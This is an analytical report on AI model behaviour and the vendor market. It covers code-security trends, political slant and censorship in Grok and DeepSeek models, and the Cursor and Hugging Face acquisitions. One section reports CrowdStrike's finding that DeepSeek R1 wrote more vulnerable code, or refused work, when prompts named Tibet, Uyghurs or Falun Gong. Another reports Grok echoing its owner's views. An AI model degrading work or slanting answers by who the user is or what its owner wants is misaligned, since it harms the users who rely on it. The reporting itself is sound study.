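Every developer's newest flagship wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the developer's first. The share of OpenAI's programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30% to 13%. Google's share barely changed because, although Gemini's code became more secure, the share that worked rose almost as fast, from 69% to 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote working but insecure code 28% of the time. For both companies, this share was slightly higher in the newest version than in the middle one, but the researchers tested each version only against the first, so these small rises may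 mean nothing.

Newer models did clearly worse on some weaknesses, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never made an error called integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the memory reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made it more often than any other developer's newest model. Several of the weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks, however, so these results may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

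Earlier studies were less encouraging. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found that GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Llama 3 more often than CodeLlama. It covered only eight models, and CodeLlama specialized in programming, so its lead over a general model is less surprising. In a 2026 study, Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap had narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Meta's open-weight Llama. De Moura and colleagues set out to extend that study and found that all five developers of open-weight models had narrowed the gap, so Llama seems to have been unrepresentative of the others.

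The researchers found the cause of one regression by reading the code. In a text-search task, older models wrote code that searched for the exact words, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that accepts patterns. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can make such a search run for so long that the program stops responding. The newer code can do more, but a test that checked only whether the search worked would miss this flaw.

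## Political slant, censorship and the owner

A political slant usually benefits someone, unlike a bug in the code a model writes, so people who notice a slant tend to suspect the model's owner. Researchers have tested that suspicion in two ways. Some ask models from different vendors the same questions to see whether differences in the answers match differences between the owners. Others follow one vendor's model over time to see whether its answers change when the owner wants them to.

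### The same questions for every vendor

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked a range of popular models to describe politically prominent people in the six official UN languages, then analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. Models from different parts of the world judged people differently. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models split into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one. The researchers concluded that a model's stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview. However, the same model could also give different judgements in different languages, which ownership can't explain.

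Other researchers have found similar political leanings in models from different owners. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, 96.3% of models scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. In another, models matched left-wing parties more than 75% of the time on the Wahl-O-Mat, which German voters use to compare parties. If rival owners sell models with much the same slant, the slant probably comes from something the models share, such as training text from the internet.

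xAI's Grok is a useful test because its owner's views are so well known. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has often complained about left-wing bias in AI. Yet when the political scientist Andrew Hall and two colleagues asked Americans to judge how models released by late summer 2025 answered contentious political questions, people rated Grok the most left-wing of all. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that even Democrats saw a left-wing bias in almost every model.

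A year later, a different test found nearly the opposite. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the November 2026 US midterm elections. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) adds that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

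The prompt required the models to name one candidate without hedging. The answers therefore showed which party each model favored but not how strongly, since a model with a slight preference would give the same answer as one with a strong preference. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that ChatGPT declines to recommend candidates. This objection is fair for ordinary ChatGPT users but matters less for a company that builds its own product on the developer interface. Parikh also got recommendations from the consumer apps with simple prompts.

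The evaluation firm Vetto reached a different conclusion, finding that Grok 4.3 stayed neutral more often than the other models it tested. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. Vetto had a model play the user in 54 political scenarios, each lasting 26 to 30 messages, and had four other models judge the replies.

Tests have variously rated Grok as the most left-wing model, the most neutral model and reliably Republican. They covered different versions, so some of the disagreement may reflect real change. But they also measured different things: how answers strike readers, whether the model stays balanced in a long conversation, and what it picks when it has to choose. A buyer who sees only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the owner.

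### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

The evidence that models reflect their makers' politics is stronger for Chinese models on Chinese politics. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

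The rates behind that ratio were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English replies and 12% of its Chinese ones agreed with misleading party talking points, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The test used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI ran the weights on its own computers, so the slant came from the model itself and not from a filter on DeepSeek's service.

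CAISI had an interest in the results. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The test also checked only for Chinese government claims, so it couldn't show whether American models favour the US government's views. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test, and groups outside the US government have found similar censorship. *Controlling information in the age of AI* put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots, which mostly refused to answer or followed the Chinese government's position.

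In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. It used a larger set of questions than in September, so the scores from the two evaluations are not comparable. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points, much like DeepSeek's R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic, and CAISI calls it "relatively uncensored" in those three languages. By contrast, the three chatbots in the other test gave almost identical answers in Chinese, English, French and Japanese. One possible reason is that consumer chatbots may have extra filters, which CAISI avoided by running the weights itself.

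The wording of a question can also affect the answer. A writer for the Internet Governance Project (2025) got franker answers from DeepSeek R1 by asking it to calculate the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan instead of asking whether China would annex the island. The answer was that an invasion seemed unlikely and that China might not win. This was one person's conversation, but it suggests that a fixed list of questions captures only some of the answers a model can give.

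DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, was the company's most strictly controlled version up to then, according to figures from the non-profit SpeechMap cited by the China Media Project (2025). It answered sensitive questions with standard government phrases more often than earlier versions did. An article in Just Security claims that every new Chinese model follows the government line more closely, in English as well as Chinese. CAISI's results don't support that. In December 2025 it still called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although it had since tested the newer DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

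It is hard to say what has happened since, because CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 contain no censorship scores. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers safety rather than political slant. DeepSeek paid for this outside evaluation but had no power to change its findings.

### Sensitive words and insecure code

A political slant would be a security problem in the narrow sense if it affected work unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike looked for such an effect in DeepSeek R1 and reported its study in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, which told the model whom it was working for. One version might mention a bank, another a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike sent each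 combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model, and had another language model grade the code.

When the prompt had no added description, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare gives 16% for one of the Western open models in the test, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline, which is about eight more vulnerable programs per hundred.

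That figure is weak evidence on its own. Each version of the prompt received 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 replies, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. The grading model was also wrong about 9% of the time when CrowdStrike checked it against a human, although this would distort the comparison only if it made more mistakes on some prompts than on others. The overall pattern is stronger evidence. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), whereas chance would have spread the bad results across all the prompts.

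CrowdStrike found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a full plan for the program in its visible reasoning, then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so the behaviour must have come from training.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to follow them may have led it to associate certain names with bad things in general. That would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of behavior changes its behavior in unrelated areas. Researchers have produced this effect by training models on insecure code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this explanation, but a customer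 in Tibet would get worse code whether or not the flaws were intended.

It is unclear whether models derived from a Chinese model inherit such traits. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's replies, often showed even stronger biases than R1. But CTGT, an American company that builds customised models, got the opposite result with political answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT trained a smaller model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and gave both models 152 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about China. V4 Flash denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the derived model said that there was. The two companies tested different behaviours in different models, so both results could be right. CTGT also tested only one original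 model and one derived model, and it sells derived models itself, though none based on Chinese models.

### Grok under one owner

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner trying to change a model's politics, partly because Musk comments publicly on its answers. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and the company removed the instruction.

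On 14 May, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, but did not say who. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review before staff changed them and monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

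In June, Musk objected publicly when Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more common than left-wing violence, and said he was working on it. On 6 July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. Two days later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised on 12 July. It blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours, not the underlying model. xAI said the update had restored old instructions, including one not to fear offending politically correct people, and had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

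That same week, Simon Willison found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treats this as the real "smoking gun". But Willison saw no instruction to do this in the system prompt and thought the behavior probably resulted from Grok having information about who owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt. If this explanation is right, an owner's opinions can influence a model's answers without anyone instructing it to follow them.

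The New York Times tried to measure the overall effect by asking successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk seems to have had more success changing individual answers. When Grok gave misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to fix the answer in the morning, and the next day's version gave low fertility rates instead.

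By late 2026, Grok's web searches seemed to affect its politics more than its weights did. Convovo repeated its test on 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one and nobody in five. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. With search on, Grok linked to X in 41% of its answers, to a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% and to the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, alongside non-partisan sources. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was largely in its weights, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. Thirty races is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

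Convovo also noticed that a request to Grok's developer interface carried about 1,240 extra tokens that users could neither see nor remove. These could be instructions about politics or something routine, such as directions for using the search tool. Bot Mutiny says the company, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond in time to comment on the study.

### Separating the causes

A model's political slant may suit its owner without resulting from the owner's wishes. The training text, the language of the question, the developer's choices in later training, and the law can all produce such a slant. Outside testers can easily isolate some of these causes by changing one factor and keeping the rest the same.

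| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | One model, one question, several languages | Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese and English |
| Web sources | One model with search on and off | Grok 4.7 in 30 races |
| System prompt | The same weights under the old and new prompts | Possible for Grok, where xAI has published the prompts |
| Vendor's filters | The vendor's service against the raw weights | Possible for DeepSeek's open-weight models |
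| Later training | The model before and after that training | Possible where the developer releases both |
| Law | Several vendors under one law, or one vendor before and after a new law | Chinese models and the 2023 rules |
| Owner's order | Internal records or witnesses | None public for Grok or DeepSeek |

Training data is hard to examine because vendors disclose little about it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying it trained V3-Base, the model underlying V3 and R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books. This description doesn't show how much of the text came from Chinese sites that the state already censors. Testers could instead compare V3-Base with the finished models, because any censorship that appears only in the finished models must come from later training.

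The law can't fully explain the differences among Chinese models. The rules that CrowdStrike cites took effect in August 2023, before DeepSeek released either R1 or the stricter R1-0528, and they cover all the Chinese developers that Buyl and colleagues found to differ. Developers evidently have some choice in how they comply. Officials may also have pressured DeepSeek between the two releases, which no test of the models could rule out.

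Studies that track models over time also have to account for changes in the world. Fortune (2025) describes a project in which MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions about the 2024 US election almost every day and collected more than 16 million replies. If all of these models shift at once, the cause is probably the news, while a shift in only one suggests that its vendor is responsible, though it doesn't identify any particular person there.

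Musk has controlled xAI since he founded it, and DeepSeek has not been sold, so neither Grok nor DeepSeek provides evidence of what a change of control does. To measure the effect of a sale, researchers would need to record a model's answers before the sale, repeat the questions afterwards, and compare any change with changes in models from vendors whose control did not change.

### Manipulation or disclosure

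Some people treat any influence by an owner or government as manipulation. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the chairmen of two US congressional committees wrote that a company that adopts a model also takes in "the influence of those who developed and trained it" (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). They added that the developers increasingly answer to the Chinese government. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security.

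Others reply that every model embeds somebody's values, so the remedy is to disclose those values and let people choose among models. Buyl and colleagues worry that efforts to make models "unbiased" could become political tools. People already have some choice. Brookings points to Gab AI and Truth Search, chatbots from conservative social media companies that want to counter a liberal bias in mainstream chatbots. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and Apple's former chief privacy officer, told Albergotti that Chinese models are "raw materials" and questioned whether banning them makes sense.

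Being able to choose a chatbot helps people who know its politics when they pick it, but does much less for an employee whose company chose the model or a customer whose vendor later changes the prompt. Disclosure helps only if it is complete and up to date, which is hard to check, as Grok's 1,240 hidden tokens show. The harm from a slanted chatbot may be modest, since the best randomised study of hidden persuasion found very little effect on opinions.

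The US government has combined disclosure with a rule about content, but only for models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December memo from the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. Models must be "truth-seeking", which means putting accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral and not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025).

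Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules, and the memo also asks them to make existing contracts comply. Vendors must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that vendors that break the new clauses could lose their contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on the memo in May.

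Vought defends the rules as a way to increase public trust in AI. The government is also a customer and may specify what it wants to buy. If the bias measurements became public, other buyers could use them too. Critics object to the government defining neutrality. Brookings notes that the order's broad definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many scholars regard as subjects of research. If a vendor adjusts a model to satisfy this definition, the model has a new slant chosen by the administration in power, and a later administration could write a different definition into its contracts.

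If vendors measure their own models' bias and are free to choose the test, they could pick whichever one makes their model look most neutral. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* argues that a model's measured slant depends on the test, and the results for Grok support this. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate models before agencies use them. A common test would at least make vendors' results comparable, but the government would then both define neutrality and grade models on it.

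## Acquisitions that changed access to models

Cursor, a program that helps people write software with AI, got a new controlling owner in August 2026, unlike xAI and DeepSeek. The buyer was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns Grok. Two weeks later, Cursor's users learned that they would lose OpenAI's models. OpenAI made that decision, but it did not complain of anything SpaceX had done to Cursor.

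### The sale of Cursor

The start-up Anysphere created Cursor. Semafor explained in June 2026 that subscribers pay a monthly fee and choose among models from several vendors, who get paid for what the subscribers use. Programmers who use GPT or Claude through Cursor depend on contracts between Cursor and the vendors, and are not parties to those contracts. Cursor also has its own models, called Composer.

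Cursor (2026) traces the sale to a partnership it announced in April with SpaceXAI, the AI business SpaceX gained by absorbing Musk's xAI. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 together in July, and the purchase closed on 14 August. Cursor told customers that SpaceX's computers would let it offer more capable models at lower cost.

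On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shutoff on 12 November, 76 days later, and described this as the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models but get no new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's next model.

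The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, which gives suppliers a reason to decide early. SpaceX had owned Cursor for only fourteen days, but if OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost the right to cancel. OpenAI instead judged SpaceX by the record of Musk's other companies. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

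Musk's admission was about distillation, which means training one model on the replies of another. This can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights or training data. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, explains why Cursor would be a good source of such replies. Through Cursor, users give OpenAI's models a steady supply of real programming work, from writing code to finding faults in it. After the sale, one company controlled both that supply and Grok, a model that could learn from it. IDC adds that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

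OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw. It sells a rival programming tool, Codex, and IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex by removing a leading competitor that offered the same models. Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's decision was due to its distrust of Musk and how much to its business interests.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, who now works for SpaceX, said he was talking to OpenAI about a solution. He also wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business" (Gear Live, 2026). Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would devote more computing power to Claude in Cursor.

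### What Cursor's users stood to lose

Truell said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). That figure suggests most users would hardly have noticed the loss, although the share could be quite different depending on whether traffic means requests or tokens.

A programmer known as Theo made this objection in a video, which is available in a machine-written summary, YouTube Summaries' *OpenAI Cuts Off Cursor After the SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Theo was an early investor in Cursor, so the criticism went against his own interest. He pointed out that OpenAI's models use fewer tokens than Claude for similar work. On Cursor's own benchmark, OpenAI's Sol used about 28,000 tokens per task and Claude Fable about 103,000. If Truell counted tokens, and if every other model in Cursor used as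 many as Fable, then OpenAI's share of the tasks was

(5 / 28) / (5 / 28 + 95 / 103) = 16%

Theo's own estimate was 15%. He also cited another comparison with a smaller gap, 17,000 tokens against 36,000, which gives 10% by the same calculation. These estimates depend on what Truell was counting, and if he meant requests, the figure is still 5%.

An average also hides the people who used nothing else. For them, OpenAI published a help page with three ways to continue.

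| Route | Who bills the user | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own OpenAI API key | OpenAI, at its API prices | Cursor's chat and agent, when they run on the user's computer |
| OpenAI's Codex extension | OpenAI, through a ChatGPT subscription or an API key | Codex only, in its own panel inside Cursor |
| A gateway or host such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure | The gateway or host | The same as an API key, if the service is compatible |

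Each route required an account with another company and, for many users, a second bill. An API key or gateway would not work with Cursor's autocomplete, automatic model selection, command-line tool or the agents that run on Cursor's servers. A programmer who chatted with GPT in the editor could switch in a few minutes, but a team that had built automated jobs on Cursor's servers would have needed another vendor's model and new tests.

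Having users supply their own keys would also have benefited OpenAI. IDC notes that this creates a direct contract between OpenAI and each customer, which could make misuse easier to trace and stop than when all requests come through Cursor.

### The cutoff that did not happen

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for switching off its models, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build earlier that week, so OpenAI was supplying a tool that carried a competitor's brand.

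The existing models stayed available throughout, but access to new ones was delayed. Constantin reports that the tool now carries the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would not supply. OpenAI was already offering GPT-6 models elsewhere in the autumn, since Convovo used one for its election test. Subscribers who relied on Cursor's contract therefore seem to have waited several weeks for models that OpenAI's own customers could use. Programmers often move to the newest model soon after its release, so the delay was a real disadvantage for them, though much less serious than a cutoff.

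It is not clear why OpenAI changed its mind. The company said the agreement contains stronger protections for how SpaceX may use its models and their output. It also credited "important technical progress" by the two teams, but its announcement did not explain what the progress was. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects the deal to bring Astra to more developers and businesses. OpenAI may have been worried about distillation and found a way to limit it, or it may have used the August notice partly to bargain for better terms, or both. The end of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI alone can't explain the change, because he lost in May, months before the notice.

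Users had to plan without knowing any of this. The help page warned that Cursor might end access before 12 November and that OpenAI would confirm the official date later. A careful team would have spent September and October testing a replacement. It turned out not to need one, but a team that skipped the tests would have avoided disruption only by luck.

### Windsurf

Users of Windsurf, another AI programming tool, fared worse in June 2025, when Anthropic withdrew nearly all of the capacity through which Windsurf offered Claude 3.5 and 3.7 (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Windsurf said it got less than a week's notice of the withdrawal.

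Other hosts still provided some capacity, but not enough to meet demand. Windsurf therefore ended direct access to these models for free users and people trying out its Pro plan, who could then use them only with their own API key. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was also available with a key. To reduce the impact on users, Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the reported purchase was the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that computing power was short and that Anthropic preferred to use it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf had already said that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that it feared Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry too.

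| | Windsurf, June 2025 | Cursor, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier that acted | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Buyer | OpenAI | SpaceX |
| Stage of the sale | Reported in the press | Closed two weeks earlier |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days, later extended |
| Models already in use | Mostly withdrawn | Never withdrawn |
| Supplier's main reason | The buyer was a direct competitor | The buyer's other companies had broken contracts |

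Anthropic acted on a press report before OpenAI had taken control of the company, so a customer who watched only for completed sales would have learned of the risk too late.

Competition alone does not easily explain why Anthropic withdrew from Windsurf when a competitor was about to buy it, but gave Cursor more computing power after a competitor had bought it. Anthropic's other business interests probably account for the difference. Semafor reported that Cursor was one of Anthropic's biggest customers, and that Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus data centre. IDC considers the rental a plausible reason for Anthropic to stay on good terms with SpaceX, though this is an outsider's inference. Anthropic's public explanation, given by Brown, was that Cursor had been a reliable partner since an early Claude model.

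Anthropic may also have had a narrower way to protect itself. According to the summary of Theo's video, Anthropic had stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor early in 2026 because it was worried about distillation. If so, it blocked one competitor without cutting off Cursor's other customers. The summary is a weak source for this, but the method would be a reasonable compromise for a supplier that distrusts an application's new owner.

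### Why the supplier's reaction matters

In both cases, users lost access or nearly lost it because a supplier objected to the buyer. The buyers had not made a model worse, raised a price or changed the terms. Someone who checked SpaceX's plans for Cursor in August would have found promises of cheaper and better models, and could have believed them without seeing the risk that a supplier would object.

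The buyer's conduct may have mattered. OpenAI gave the past behaviour of Musk's companies as its reason, and a buyer with a clean record might have kept the contract. But Windsurf's case suggests that a clean record isn't always enough, since Kaplan objected only that OpenAI was a competitor and did not accuse it of breaking any agreement.

The danger therefore seems greatest when the buyer of an application competes with the company that supplies its model. Two cases are too few to measure how often suppliers react this way, and both involve programming tools, which the large AI developers also sell. Cases in which a supplier kept providing its model after a sale would attract little attention, as harmless transfers of browser extensions do.

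Suppose that in the earlier hospital example, the vendor's chief competitor had bought the application maker that built the assistant, instead of a drug wholesaler buying the model's vendor. The vendor could cancel the application maker's access to the model even if the hospital's pharmacists found nothing wrong with the assistant and the new owner wanted to keep it unchanged. Replacing the model in that example took from October until spring, so 76 days would not be enough, let alone a week. The hospital could supply its own key only if the application maker had built the product to accept one.

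European rules on switching cloud services would not have helped much. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the rules protect customers when they leave a provider, but not when the provider stops supplying them.

### What SpaceX could change

SpaceX can change what Cursor's users get, and some of the ways are less visible than a cutoff. Cursor's "Auto" setting chooses a model for the user. Cursor's owner decides how it chooses, and users can't connect their own API key to it. According to Semafor, SpaceX might want to favour Grok for financial reasons. When a subscriber uses Claude, part of the money goes to Anthropic, but when they use Grok or one of Cursor's own models, SpaceX can keep both the subscription and the payment for the model.

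IDC reports that Grok 4.6 gained meaningful use in Cursor after its release in August. Programmers may have chosen it for its quality or low price, which would be harmless, or they may have used it because Cursor promoted it. IDC's account does not separate these explanations. An outsider could do so by sending the same tasks through Cursor's Auto mode every week, recording which model answered, and checking whether Grok's share rose faster than its quality and price would justify.

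SpaceX also gained control of the Composer models, so Cursor could help test the fear that a buyer will secretly degrade or slant a model. The dispute with OpenAI provides no evidence either way, because it concerned access to models rather than their behavior. A test would require a record of Composer's replies from before 14 August.

A user who wanted the strongest model at the lowest price could reasonably welcome the sale, even though it made the supply of other companies' models less certain. Cursor gained access to far more computing power, and competition from a better Grok could lower prices elsewhere.

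### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Several other products do the same job as Cursor, but Hugging Face is harder to replace because so many products fetch their models from it. On 3 September, the head of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). He wrote that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt and run AI.

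TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) cites a report that Hugging Face had annual revenue of about $150 million, which makes Nvidia's $12.9 billion price roughly 86 times revenue. Nvidia must expect to gain something besides that income, and TechSpot suggests it would be influence over how developers find, improve and run models.

The sale would also remove a reason for Hugging Face to stay neutral. In 2023, the company raised money from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and several rival chipmakers, including AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, so it had good reason not to favour any of them. It reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia late in 2025. Huang says that Hugging Face's chief executive later approached him about a sale.

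Huang made several promises about the platform:

- It will stay open to models from every developer.
- Users will choose their own software, cloud service and chips.
- Nobody will need Nvidia's chips to build on the site or run models through it.

Nvidia has a business reason to keep them. It sells chips to people who run models, so it gains when more people run them, no matter who made them. It is also the largest contributor to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. If it drove away other developers, it would reduce the value of what it had bought.

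But Nvidia gains more when people run those models on its own chips than on AMD's or Google's. TechSpot raised this concern about neutrality a week before Huang made his promises, which address only part of it. Huang promised that Nvidia would allow other chips, but not that it would treat them equally. In his post, he doesn't say how the site will rank models in its search results, or how quickly it will fix problems that affect only a competitor's hardware. He sets no period for the promises and names nobody who could enforce them. He also doesn't say what Nvidia may do with records of which companies download which models, which would be valuable to Nvidia because it sells to nearly all of those companies.

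*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar inquiry by the US Justice Department into whether the purchase would allow Nvidia to "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to harm competitors. The report relies on two unnamed people who knew of the inquiry, and the department declined to comment. Nvidia does not control Hugging Face until the purchase closes, which it expected, as of 28 October, to happen in the first half of 2027.

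Officials can question a purchase before it happens, but companies can sometimes get much of what a purchase would give them without making one. Stan reports that the department is also examining a $20 billion deal between Nvidia and Groq, which designs chips and hosts models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives but did not buy the company, and the department reportedly wants to know if Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review. Groq's customers would not have been notified of a change of owner, even though the people who ran the company had left for Nvidia.

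Hugging Face users can download the models they rely on during the long wait before the sale closes. The users at risk are those whose programs fetch a model from the site each time they start, as web pages once fetched their script from polyfill.io. For these users, a change in the site's rules, prices or download limits is more likely than an attack like Funnull's.

### Conversations that pass to the new owner

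A sale can also give the buyer the records of what users have typed. Semafor expected Cursor's large store of data to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Theo argued that SpaceX was really paying for these records. Programmers' requests and their corrections to the replies are good material for training a model to write code. The sale causes no visible change to the data, which stays on the same computers and with the same company, but that company has a new owner. According to the summary of Theo's video, Cursor let users opt out of data collection, and that choice mattered more after the sale than most users could have expected when they made it.

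Records of private conversations are more sensitive than code. Character.AI, which runs a service where people talk with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, Futurism reported. The assets for sale to pay its debts included users' chats. Forty-two attorneys general from US states and territories objected to the sale of the chats.

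A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, but a court must still approve the sale. Character.AI announced that the service would continue and that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. What adults had confided to an AI companion would therefore go to a company they had not chosen. The exception for minors may have resulted from the attorneys general's objections, though the lawsuits could also have given the company its own reasons to leave that data out.

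## Withdrawals, retirements and changed terms

A vendor can change what its customers get without changing owners. Anthropic and OpenAI have both withdrawn models and rewritten terms under the same management, sometimes because of government pressure but more often to free computing power.

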